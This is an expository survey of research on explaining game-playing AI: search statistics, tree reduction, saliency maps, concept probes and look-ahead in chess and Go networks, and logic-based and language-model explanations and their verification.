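The strangest example comes from Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. After 4,671 simulations, the program played K12, with an estimated win probability of 55%. According to its explanation, 95 other moves had higher estimates, and the best of them, M14, was 45 points higher, at 100%. The reason given for choosing K12 was that M14's AMAF score was about 3 points lower.

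Taken literally, the program turned down a certain win because of a small difference in a secondary statistic. The obvious check is how many visits the 100% was based on, but Kowalski and colleagues list visits for only three of the 221 legal moves (1,111 for K12, 95 for E12 and 5 for K14), and M14 isn't one of them.

Judging by the other numbers, it almost certainly had very few simulations. The program classed 89 moves as "highly likely" wins and 84 as "highly likely" losses. With 221 legal moves, the position fits a 15-by-15 board with four stones on it, so the game had barely begun, and most moves are unlikely to decide it that early. If the position is roughly even and most moves have had one simulation each, about half of them will show 100% and the other half 0%. If the move had kept winning over hundreds of simulations, the search would also have visited it more and more often, and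 the program would probably have played it.

AMAF may still have influenced the choice. For the three moves with published visits, the AMAF estimates are 0.551, 0.544 and 0.508, in the same order as the visits, and GRAVE could well have steered the search away from M14 after a lucky start. But this explains how the visits were distributed. The printed text omits the reason for the choice, which is that K12's estimate rested on many simulations and M14's almost certainly didn't. If the visit count confirms this, a better explanation would be "M14 won the few simulations that tried it, which is too few to trust."

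The program can produce this kind of explanation. In an Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe example, it reports that a rival move had a slightly higher average but fewer visits, and gives the visits as the reason for its choice. For Gomoku, printing M14's visit count would answer most of the question. Running the search again without GRAVE would test the AMAF part of the explanation, and running a few hundred simulations through M14 would show whether it was a good move.

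Kowalski and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept. Their examples show that these statistics can reveal facts that visit counts and averages do not. They report no user study, so whether players understand the explanations, or notice when one is wrong, remains an open question.

### Cut a large tree down to a readable size

All of this requires knowing which part of the tree to read. In *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI*, Bustin and Goldman (2024) try to shrink the tree automatically while keeping the parts where the search had real alternatives.

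They measure this with entropy, a quantity from information theory that is high when probability is spread evenly and zero when one option has all of it. At each position, they treat each move's share of the visits as a probability, p, and compute −Σ p · log₂ p. For X, Y and Z, the shares are 0.75, 0.025 and 0.225, which gives 0.93 bits. Three equal shares would give 1.58 bits. The entropy of a whole tree is its root's entropy plus the average entropy of the branches below, weighted by their visits. The program can update it along with the visit counts during backpropagation, which takes little extra computation.

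Bustin and Goldman then look for the set of branches to remove that leaves the highest value of

**H − β · log₂(A) · M**

- H is the entropy of the remaining tree, in bits.
- M is the number of positions left in it.
- A is the number of actions available at each position.
- β sets how heavily size counts against entropy.

The factor log₂(A) is the maximum entropy of one position, so it puts size in bits too. A tree with M positions has 2ᴹ possible sets of removals, too many to try, so Bustin and Goldman use greedy methods that pick removals one position at a time. The version that did best overall lists promising removals and checks each against the tree left by earlier removals.

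The tests used simulated driving, with seven possible actions for the car and trees of about 100 positions. The combined score improved most at the strongest setting of β, but mainly because the trees got smaller, and even the best method lost 30% of the entropy at that setting. At half that setting or less, some methods kept the entropy the same or raised it slightly.

Entropy can rise because removing a branch changes the average over the others. Suppose the program played X and every reply after X is forced, so the branch below it has zero entropy, while the branches below Y and Z have 3 bits each. The whole tree then has 1.68 bits. Removing X raises this to 3.47 and takes out about 600 positions, so the formula counts removing the chosen move as a large improvement. Bustin and Goldman did track what happened to the main line in their reduced trees, but the formula has no safeguard for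 it, and anyone using the formula to explain a move would have to add one.

The formula also ignores Q. A reply that refutes a move may have few visits, perhaps because the search avoided the whole branch after finding it, so the reduction can remove the very reply that would answer the student who asks "why not?" Removing a branch also rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1, so without Y, X's share appears as 77% instead of 75%. Keeping the original visit counts beside the reduced tree avoids this.

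Bustin and Goldman suggest using entropy directly in explanations, for example by saying that the algorithm is more confident about what follows one action than about what follows the others. In their example tree, 80 of 100 visits go to keeping the car's speed and lane, and no other action gets more than six. That may well reflect a clear difference in value. But a lopsided prior also concentrates visits, as it did for X and Y, and entropy can't show whether the search compared the options before settling on one or barely explored the rest.

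The method would also be slow for board games because, at each position, it considers every set of moves that it could remove. There are 128 such sets for seven actions and 2²⁵⁰ for a typical position in Go. A Go program would have to restrict the method to the few moves that received a substantial share of the visits.

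## Explain the network's judgement of a position

In an AlphaZero-style program, the search record traces the choice of a move back to priors and values from the network. The record may show that a move had a prior of 0.60, and rerunning the search with equal priors can show that the prior decided the choice. To explain what on the board led the network to that prior, or to the values at the ends of the lines, we have to examine the network itself.

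The network computes in layers. The first layer takes the position and outputs a long list of numbers, called activations. The next layer takes these as its input, and so on until the last layers produce the priors and the value. Researchers can read the activations, but this shows only what information they contain. Changing the position, or altering the activations partway through the computation, can show what the output depends on.

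### Remove a piece and see what changes

The simplest experiment is to take a piece off the board and evaluate the moves again. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses this to draw saliency maps, which highlight the pieces that matter most for a move. In its main example, White's bishop moves to b6, where it traps a black rook and queen. A white knight protects the bishop, so removing the knight ruins the move. But removing White's queen also lowers the value of the bishop move, because it lowers the value of every move. A method that measured only the drop in the bishop move's value would highlight White's queen, which has nothing to do with the trap.

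Puri and colleagues correct for this with two terms. Both use a softmax to convert the moves' values, Q, into shares that add up to 1. A move's share is exp(Q) divided by the sum of exp(Q) over all moves that are legal both with and without the piece.

- Specificity, Δp, is the chosen move's share before the removal minus its share afterwards. If every move loses the same amount of value, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0.
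- Relevance, K, compares the shares of the other moves before and after, leaving out the chosen move. K = 1 / (1 + D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the other moves keep their shares, D is 0 and K is 1.

The piece's score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, 2KΔp / (K + Δp), so it is low if either term is low.

Suppose there are 21 legal moves, and the chosen one is worth 0.70 and the others 0.40 each. The shares in the table come from a softmax over the values multiplied by 10, because values between 0 and 1 are too close together for a softmax to separate the moves well.

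| Piece removed | Effect on the values | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Every move falls by 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Knight | The chosen move falls to 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | One other move rises to 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Without the pawn, the program would have played the other move, so the pawn is part of the reason for its choice. The relevance term lowers the pawn's score because the map is meant to show which pieces make the chosen move work. A student who asks "why not the other move?" needs to know about the pawn, so a better measure for her would be how much each piece changes the gap between the two moves.

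Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with one of the new maps, and 41% and 25% with maps from two older methods. Puri and colleagues describe the 25% result as marginally better than having no map, which the figures contradict. The program drew each map for the correct move, so a good map hinted at the solution. In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. The new maps scored 0.92 for agreement with the experts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

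Both tests show that the maps pick out pieces people find relevant, but not that the maps are faithful. If a program found the right move for a strange reason, a faithful map would look wrong to the experts and probably help the players less.

The maps in the main chess tests also explain Stockfish 10, so they reflect its search and its hand-built evaluation together. To study a network alone, one could compute each Q by applying the network to the position after the move, without searching.

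Puri and colleagues list other limits. The method can't highlight an empty square, although an open line often makes a move possible. Removing pieces can create positions that could never occur in a game. The method also removes only one piece at a time. If two knights protect the bishop, removing either may change nothing, so neither gets a high score.

### Split a Go position into groups of stones

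To capture combinations like the two knights, we have to remove several pieces at once. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) does this with the value network of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. The paper measures White's advantage as the log odds v = log(V / (1 − V)), which is 0 when the game is even.

For two stones, the contribution of the pair is v with both stones on the board, minus v with each one alone, plus v with neither. If these values are 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the pair contributes 0.7 beyond what the stones contribute separately. For a group S of any size, the formula is

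**I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)**

where the sum runs over every subset T of the group, and v(T) is White's advantage when only the stones in T remain. Zhou and colleagues call this an AND interaction, because it disappears if any stone in the group is missing. They add OR interactions, which remain as long as at least one stone does. An OR interaction would handle the bishop with two protectors.

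The method analyses only five white and five black stones, because ten stones already have 1,024 subsets, and it treats the rest of the board as fixed. Most interactions are close to zero, but 100 to 250 usually remain, which is too many for a person to learn from. Zhou and colleagues so look for smaller groups of stones that appear in many interactions. Each group receives a share of every interaction that contains all its stones, in proportion to the group's size. For example, a pair receives two thirds of a three-stone interaction.

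With the help of professional Go players, they chose 50 groups and calculated these totals. Many of the totals made sense to the professionals. In one game, adding a particular white stone to a group reduced the group's contribution to White's advantage, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move.

Other results confused them. In the same game, one group of three stones contributed 1.00 in White's favour, while another group that shared two of those stones contributed 1.15 in Black's. In a different game, two groups of four that differed by a single stone contributed 1.34 for White and 1.71 for Black. In an even position, the first of these contributions alone would raise White's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.79, and the second alone would lower it from 0.50 to 0.15.

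Zhou and colleagues hope that cases like these will teach people something new about Go. They might, but the network's values may also be unreliable on strange boards. Many of the 1,024 boards are lopsided, whereas the two sides in real games have about the same number of stones. The researchers found that the network's output levels off on lopsided boards and subtracted an average correction, but an average can't fix every odd arrangement. One way to check whether a surprising value is reliable would be to search realistic positions with and without the puzzling group.

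The contributions add up to the network's output, but this also proves little, because the formula guarantees it for any function, including one that assigns a random value to each board. The real finding is that relatively few groups account for most of the output. This shortens the description but doesn't establish that the network computes its value group by group.

### Probe for concepts that people already have

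Removing pieces shows which squares and stones affect the network's judgement, but players also think about ideas such as king safety. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looks for these ideas in AlphaZero's chess network, which learned entirely from games against itself.

They first expressed each concept as a formula that gives a number for any position. They took many from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, they then trained a probe, a weighted sum that predicts the concept's value from the 16,384 activations in one layer. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero to limit how much the probe could compute itself rather than read from the activations. They typically trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others.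 They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training.

Two controls helped interpret the results. A probe trained on the raw board showed how much the network's computation added, and one trained to predict random numbers showed how well the method could fit meaningless values.

Many concepts became easy to predict, often starting after about 32,000 of the million training steps. From 64,000 steps on, probes after ten layers accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score. The probes for threats were most accurate in an early layer and much less accurate in later ones. The network may use this information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

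McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the prediction was more favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave such captures to the quiescence search, but AlphaZero has no quiescence search, so its network has to take them into account.

A probe may decode a concept that the network does not use to choose its move. Suppose a network for the stone game stores the remainder when the number of stones is divided by four, and uses that remainder to choose a move. A probe could tell perfectly whether the number of stones is even, because it is even when the remainder is 0 or 2, but the network never uses evenness to make its choice.

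McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation and may detect something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. Researchers could test for this by changing the concept and checking whether the output changes, but concepts are often tied together. For example, if a queen is pinned against its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Researchers can alter the network's activations instead, but this may create combinations that never occur in normal play, so the output may mean very little.

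### Find concepts that people lack and teach them

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that strong chess players don't have yet.

They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each, they ran MCTS and compared the line that the search preferred with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a set of weights, v, such that

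**v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻**

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the preferred and rejected lines. The weighted sum should therefore be at least as high along the preferred line, as if that line had more of some quality. (For a quality that the plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.) Of all the weights that satisfied this, they took those with the smallest total size.

With thousands of activations and only a few lines to compare, some weights will often satisfy the inequality even when they mean nothing. Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters. The first tested whether they could teach the concept to another network. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on less than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions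 from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only concepts that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than activations from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

They also tested whether such weights can affect play. When they pushed the activations in the direction of a known strategic concept, the network found more of the correct moves in puzzles about that concept. The test shows an effect on play, which a probe alone cannot, but it covered only concepts that people already knew, not the new ones.

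Four grandmasters, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800, then tried to learn the new concepts. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
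| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

These percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the players solved five, three, two and one more puzzles, raising the group's total from 13 out of 52 to 24. The result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions. The players may have learned the particular concepts or got better at guessing AlphaZero's moves. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, as Schut and colleagues note that difficulty varied.

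The players learned from examples, without anyone naming the concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster explained that the advanced pawn would give White a target to attack. The network's weights had helped select a good example, but the explanation came from the grandmaster. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses language models to propose concepts in words. It scores how well the concepts apply to new positions, not whether they match the engine's internal reasoning.

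### Test whether the network looks ahead

A concept such as king safety describes the current position, but a network might also compute what could happen next. McGrath and colleagues found a hint of this in AlphaZero, where a probe could predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea by intervention, using the network that supplies the priors in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, without any search.

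This network keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares through all 15 layers, so researchers can look for information about a future move in the activations of the squares it involves. The standard version also takes earlier positions as input. Jenner and colleagues adapted it to use only the current position, and a follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), uses their adapted version.

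The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the information it stores at the h4 square should affect the probability it gives to the knight move.

Their main method, activation patching, works as follows:

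1. Make a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affects Leela's choice but hardly affects the weaker network's.
2. Run Leela's network on both the original and the altered position.
3. Run it on the original again, but at one layer, replace the activations of one square with those from the altered position.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

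A large fall means the square held information the network needed at that layer. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers expected large effects on this square, the square where the first move lands, and the altered square. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

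They also found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Cutting this single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. This result alone would have the same weakness as any other probe, but the interventions show that the network uses information stored on that square.

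A search record may show that the knight move had a high prior before the search had examined the rook's move to h4. In positions like this one, the checkmate could still have contributed to that prior, because the network may have used information about the line before the search reached it. The record can't rule this out, since it only shows when the search reached each line.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where looking ahead was likely to matter, many of them involving sacrifices, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects are weaker in the rest of the chosen puzzles. The method also needs a known best line, so it's much harder to use when the network prefers a wrong move for reasons nobody has identified.

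### When the network finds a move and rejects it

A network may represent a winning line without playing it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network by reading off the move it would choose if the computation effectively stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles where the top move was correct at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They counted only puzzles where the full network would find the rest of the winning line once the first move had been played.

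Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests from the earlier study on these puzzles and found similar patterns, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The look-ahead was working, so something else had overridden it. In 87% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. When they altered the activations to weaken the network's preference for safe play, it chose the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. This is good evidence that the preference can cause the override. But making the network play more aggressively would help it find many sacrifices whatever had caused the original error, so the figure may overstate how often the preference for safe play was the cause.

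The late layers do far more good than harm overall. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the version without the last layer had an Elo rating of 1,670, while the full network reached 2,268. A preference for safety is probably right in most positions but wrong in some that make good puzzles.

In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value output was higher after the correct move than after the move it preferred. A full program with search would therefore have a good chance of correcting the mistake, although the low prior would delay the first visits to the correct move.

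Finding a line inside the network is therefore not enough to explain a move. The network can represent a forced checkmate, use it to raise the probability of the right move, and still give a higher probability to a quiet alternative. A faithful explanation of the quiet move would have to mention the bias toward safe moves that outweighed the checkmate.

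## Put the reasons into words and test them

An explainer may have visit counts, expected lines, the results of rerun searches and some evidence about the network, but a reader wants a few sentences. A developer can produce these sentences by filling in fixed templates, evaluating logical queries on the search tree, or giving the search record to a language model to write up. Any of these methods can pick facts that don't answer the question or misstate the relevant facts.

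### Templates, and which facts readers want

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "The program took [two] because that move had [780] of [800] visits." Code uses rules to choose which sentences to print and copies the numbers from the record, so the text can't misquote a number unless the code has a bug. But a template can't give a reason its designer didn't foresee, and a list of correct numbers may leave out the one that matters, such as M14's visit count in Gomoku.

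Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023), in *Explainable Search: An Exploratory Study in SameGame*, surveyed 22 people to find out which facts are worth including in an explanation. SameGame is a one-player puzzle in which the player removes groups of same-coloured blocks from a 15-by-15 board. Removing a group of n blocks scores (n − 2)² points, which rewards building large groups. The researchers ran MCTS on nine boards and used templates to produce nine kinds of explanation. Each kind used statistics from the search (such as the best score found after a move), features of the board (such as the size of the groups), or both. It described only the position after the move, compared the move with the other moves, or described the expected line. The table shows how useful people found each kind, on a scale from 1 to 5.

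| Where the facts came from | Search statistics | Board features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position after the move | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| Comparison with other moves | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Expected line | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

Each kind of explanation appeared on a different board, so the score in a single cell may partly depend on how difficult its board was. The row and column averages are more reliable, because every row and column includes all three games and all three stages of play. Board features averaged 3.79 and search statistics 2.47, even though 18 of the 22 people were experts in AI.

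Readers therefore preferred explanations that justified a move to explanations of what caused the program to choose it. A typical explanation based on board features was that "the resulting board has bigger clusters on average". The program's simulations favour large clusters, but the search compares moves by the scores they lead to, not by average cluster size.

Sironi and colleagues also wrote one deceptive explanation by hand, giving bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for a rejected one. People rated its usefulness at 3.45, higher than four of the nine genuine kinds of explanation. The researchers suspect its length made it look complete and distracted readers from checking it against the board.

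### Logical queries on the search tree

A simple template uses a few numbers from the record, but many questions concern a whole set of positions, such as whether a player has an answer to every reply. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express such questions. In CTL, A means "on every branch" and E means "on at least one branch". X refers to the next position, F to some later position, and G to all later positions.

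Suppose the program takes two stones from ten, leaving eight. The formula AX EX (four stones left) is then true, meaning that whatever the opponent does next, the program can leave four. If the program takes three instead, leaving seven, the formula is false because the opponent can take three and leave four herself. The check also identifies the position where the formula fails, so the explainer can answer "Why not take three?" by naming the reply that refutes that move.

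An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, applied this method to a transit service that uses MCTS to assign passengers to vehicles. It isn't a game, but the program searches a tree in the same way. The explainer works in four steps:

1. The user fills in a question form, such as "Is [passenger 1] expected to be [dropped off] [late]?"
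2. The program turns the question into a formula. In this case, AG (estimated arrival ≤ requested time + allowed delay) means that the passenger is never too late.
3. It checks the positions in the search tree against the formula and records the size of each violation.
4. A second set of templates reports the result, for example that the delay averages 23 minutes, ranges from 19 to 27, and occurs about 10% of the time.

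If the user asks why the program didn't choose another vehicle, it first checks whether that vehicle would break a fixed rule, such as its passenger limit, and then whether it would be less efficient. If the search barely explored the alternative, the user can ask for more simulations of it.

The logic is exact, but the tree it is applied to may be incomplete. In the stone game, if the search has never tried the reply that refutes taking three, the formula will hold in the tree even though it is false in the game. The 10% figure has a similar weakness. It is based on violations counted among the positions in the tree, and MCTS explores promising branches more, so the share may differ from the real probability of a late arrival.

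An and colleagues asked 82 people to compare three explanations in each of five scenarios: text from the logic-based explainer, a map showing vehicles and broken rules, and a picture of the search tree with its scores. On average, people rated the text higher than both alternatives for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. Its lead was larger among the roughly 40% who knew nothing about MCTS. But both alternatives were pictures, so the survey can't separate the benefit of the logic from the benefit of having an explanation in words, and text from simple templates might have done just as well.

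The survey also compared question types, with inconsistent results. An and colleagues conclude that "why not?" answers had the most sufficient detail, but these answers have the lowest overall rating in the paper, 4.28, compared with 4.33 and 4.35 for the other two types. Averaging the ratings for the five scenarios gives 4.37 for "why not?" and 4.23 and 4.18 for the others, which supports their conclusion. Either way, the differences are too small to guide a design.

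The question forms limit users to questions the logic can handle. *Combining LLMs with a logic-based framework to explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the forms with a language model that translates free-form questions into logic. The evidence still comes from checking the tree, but if the model mistranslates a question, the user could now get a correct answer to a different one.

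### Language models and the two risks of moving down

Lu and colleagues object that, even with a language model, an expert has to define new variables and formulas for every new task. Their system omits the logic and gives the search statistics to the language model Llama 3.3, which writes the explanation. They tested it on FrozenLake, in which an agent must cross a grid of slippery ice without falling into the holes.

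The language model first identifies the type of question and the position, action or path it concerns. The system then checks for missing evidence and, if necessary, expands the tree from there. Lu and colleagues tested these steps on 21 questions that they had written and paired with saved trees:

| Step | Correct |
|---|---|
| Identify the type of question | 18 of 21 |
| Identify the position | 20 of 21 |
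| Identify the action | 15 of 21 |
| Identify the path | 19 of 21 |
| Decide whether the evidence is sufficient | 21 of 21 |

The step for missing evidence uses hand-written rules and human input, not the language model, so its perfect score doesn't show how well the model performs. The weakest step is identifying the action, and a mistake there can lead the system to explain the wrong move.

Lu and colleagues then checked whether the finished explanations mentioned the main evidence. According to their text, 15 of 21 explanations mentioned the action the agent chose, and 16 of 18 mentioned the action the user had asked about, but their table gives 16 of 21 and 19 of 19. On either count, about a quarter of the explanations left out the agent's choice, which they were supposed to explain. The count for mentioning the risk is 19 of 21 in both the text and the table.

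An explanation can mention the right evidence but report it incorrectly. In the published example, a user asks why the agent chose to move left. The generated explanation gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. According to the explanation, the agent rejected moving down because it was too risky. But moving left has a risk of 58.4%, so the argument makes no sense with the lower figure.

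Under FrozenLake's rules, the 34.1% figure is impossible, assuming that the test used the standard four-by-four map and that risk means the chance of falling into a hole. The agent is standing with a hole to its left and another to its right. It moves in the intended direction a third of the time and slips to each side a third of the time. If it tries to move down, it therefore falls into a hole at least two times in three.

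The same rules also show problems in the rest of the explanation. If the agent tries to move left, it falls into the left hole one time in three, and otherwise slips up or down. Moving right gives the same chances with the other hole, so the two actions are equally good. Their recorded risks, 58.4% and 60.0%, differ only because the search used random samples. Yet the explanation gives the risk of moving right as a reason for rejecting it, and never mentions moving up.

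A much better explanation would be: "There is a hole on each side of you. If you aim at one of them, you fall in one time in three. If you aim up or down, you fall in two times in three." This would also teach the user that, surprisingly, the best move is towards a hole.

A simple program could have caught the contradictory risk figures by comparing every number in the text with the record. Press and Golubev build a similar safeguard into their chess explanations. Code records the facts behind an explanation and puts them into sentence patterns, and a language model rewrites the sentences to make them easier to read. A script then checks the piece locations, material counts and other claims it can verify. If a rewrite fails, the model writes another, and if none passes, the system prints the original sentences.

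| Method | Main strength | Typical failure | Work needed for a new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Numbers match the record | The important fact is missing | New sentences and rules |
| Logical queries | Can check many positions at once | The tree lacks the position that would refute the claim | New variables and formulas |
| Language model | Handles free-form questions | The text misreports or omits evidence | Little, but every text needs checking |

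### Check chess commentary one claim at a time

Language models also write chess commentary without a search record, from just the position and the move. The result can sound expert even when the pieces aren't where the commentary puts them. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, check such commentary with a method called ACT-Eval:

1. A language model splits the commentary into separate claims, keeping with each claim the moves it depends on.
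2. It splits each claim into smaller facts.
3. A judge, also a language model, checks the facts with chess tools. These can look up the piece on a square, list the squares it attacks, play out a line or ask Stockfish for an evaluation.
4. The judge compares the verified claims with points that experts made about the same move.

One claim in the paper is that a queen move to e4 centralizes the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to invade along the e-file. The tools confirm that the queen is in the centre, but it doesn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the e-file. The whole claim fails because every part must pass. The method excludes strategic claims that the tools can't check.

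The benchmark has 325 positions, each with a move to explain. They include 75 from a textbook, 50 from annotated tournament games and 200 critical positions that the researchers selected with a program. Expert points are available for the first 125. Hebbar and colleagues tested several models, with and without the tools. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show what the tools help with:

| Measure | Without tools | With tools |
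|---|---|---|
| Small facts that failed the check | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| Claims with every part correct | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| Expert points covered | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| F1 score for detecting bad moves | 12.5 | 97.6 |

The test counts a move as bad if it lowers the player's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. The F1 score combines the share of criticized moves that are bad with the share of bad moves that the commentary criticizes. It is more informative than accuracy here, because a commentator who never criticized anything would be correct on 84.5% of the moves but have an F1 score of 0.

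Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticized 39 of the 265 moves in this test, and only five were among the 41 bad ones. Choosing 39 moves at random would have caught about six. With tools, it criticized 43 and caught all 41. But the tools include Stockfish's assessment of the move, and Stockfish also supplied the correct answers. As Hebbar and colleagues acknowledge, the improvement mainly shows that the model can use the engine's assessment, not that it is better at judging chess.

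Having the verdict didn't help GPT-5.4 find the experts' reasons. Some other models covered more of them with tools, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's coverage rose from 30.1% to 57.2%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools had the highest coverage, at 60.9%. A tool can check whether one piece attacks another, but the model still has to select the facts that matter from many true ones.

In one position, for example, Black checks with the queen, and White's king has to step aside. A black rook then captures a bishop with check, opening a diagonal so that Black's queen can take White's. One commentary explained this and covered both of the experts' points. Another called the queen check the strongest move and described various threats against the king. Each claim was defensible, but the commentary left out the line that wins the queen and covered neither point. Expert lists can also omit good ideas, so commentary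 that follows a sound line not on the list gets no credit for it.

The judge also makes mistakes. Four players rated between 1800 and 2200 on the chess site Lichess checked 50 of its verdicts. They agreed with it 83% to 94% of the time when it rejected a claim, but only 14% to 57% of the time when it accepted one. The commentary's true error rates are therefore probably higher than the published ones. The judge was GPT-5.4, which also wrote some of the commentary it graded.

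Even so, checking each fact separately works much better than asking a language model for an overall grade. ACT-Eval found 264 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable facts were wrong. An earlier method that uses a language model, with some help from an engine, to grade the whole text still gave about 40% of them high relevance scores.

### Queen, a model that plays and explains

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained a model called Queen to choose a move and explain it in the same text, whereas a commentator usually explains a move that someone else chose. Queen connects a Leela Chess Zero network to a small language model, which can use the chess network's activations as it writes.

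The researchers first trained the connection on simple questions, such as which pieces can give check. They then improved the explanations with a procedure that resembles minimax in words:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the position after each of those moves.
3. Another language model combines the three explanations into a new one for the original position, including why the alternatives are worse.
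4. Stockfish compares the expected lines in the old and new explanations at the first point where they differ. If the new move there is worse or illegal, the researchers discard the new explanation.
5. The model trains on the explanations that remain.

Seven rounds raised Queen's estimated Lichess rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the grandmaster median of 2730. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger general-purpose model, reached 2071. Each estimate is based on only 32 games, but the difference between the two models is large.

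The lines that Queen gives in support of its moves are less reliable than the moves themselves. On 1,000 positions from human games, its first move avoided a mistake 97.1% of the time, but the whole line was free of mistakes only 66.6% of the time, slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 63.0%. A student who plays through Queen's lines will therefore meet a mistake in about one line in three.

The prose is weaker still. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5. It gave Queen and itself 3.51 each for the choice of lines to discuss. For the use of chess concepts, including whether they were real, it gave Queen 2.76 and itself 3.61. A model may favour its own writing, so human readers need to confirm these grades. But the training procedure makes a low score plausible. Stockfish filters out bad moves but doesn't filter out false sentences, so an imaginary pin can survive from one round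 to the next as long as the move is good. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that such errors carry over.

A model that plays and explains its moves may not be giving its real reasons. Queen, for example, could copy the move that the Leela network rates highest and then generate an explanation for it. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves. Queen's choice differed from Leela's in 538 of them, so it doesn't simply copy the network. But it could still choose its own move first and produce the reasons afterwards.

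Queen writes its prose before it states the move, so a researcher can test its reasons more directly by editing them. Suppose the model writes that it rejects a capture because the capture loses a bishop. A researcher could change that sentence to say that the capture safely wins a pawn, then let the model continue. If the model still rejects the capture, the stated reason probably had little to do with the choice.

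### Test whether an idea carries over

A true statement about a good move may be no guide to other positions, like "it leaves an even number" in the stone game. Press and Golubev test chess explanations for this weakness. They express each idea, or motif, as a short piece of code that returns true or false for a position. Stockfish then produces three groups of positions from the same starting point:

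| Group | How play continues | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The best move, followed by play that keeps the advantage | True |
| Negative | A weaker first move that gives up the advantage | False |
| Nearby negative | The best move, but a later weak move loses the advantage | False |

The language model receives four positive and four negative positions and proposes motifs that separate them. The test uses eight new positions from each of three groups: positives, negatives, and nearby negatives, which closely resemble the positives. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the positives from the negatives. But the pawn is also on d6 in nearby negatives, where the advantage is gone, so it can't be what makes the position good.

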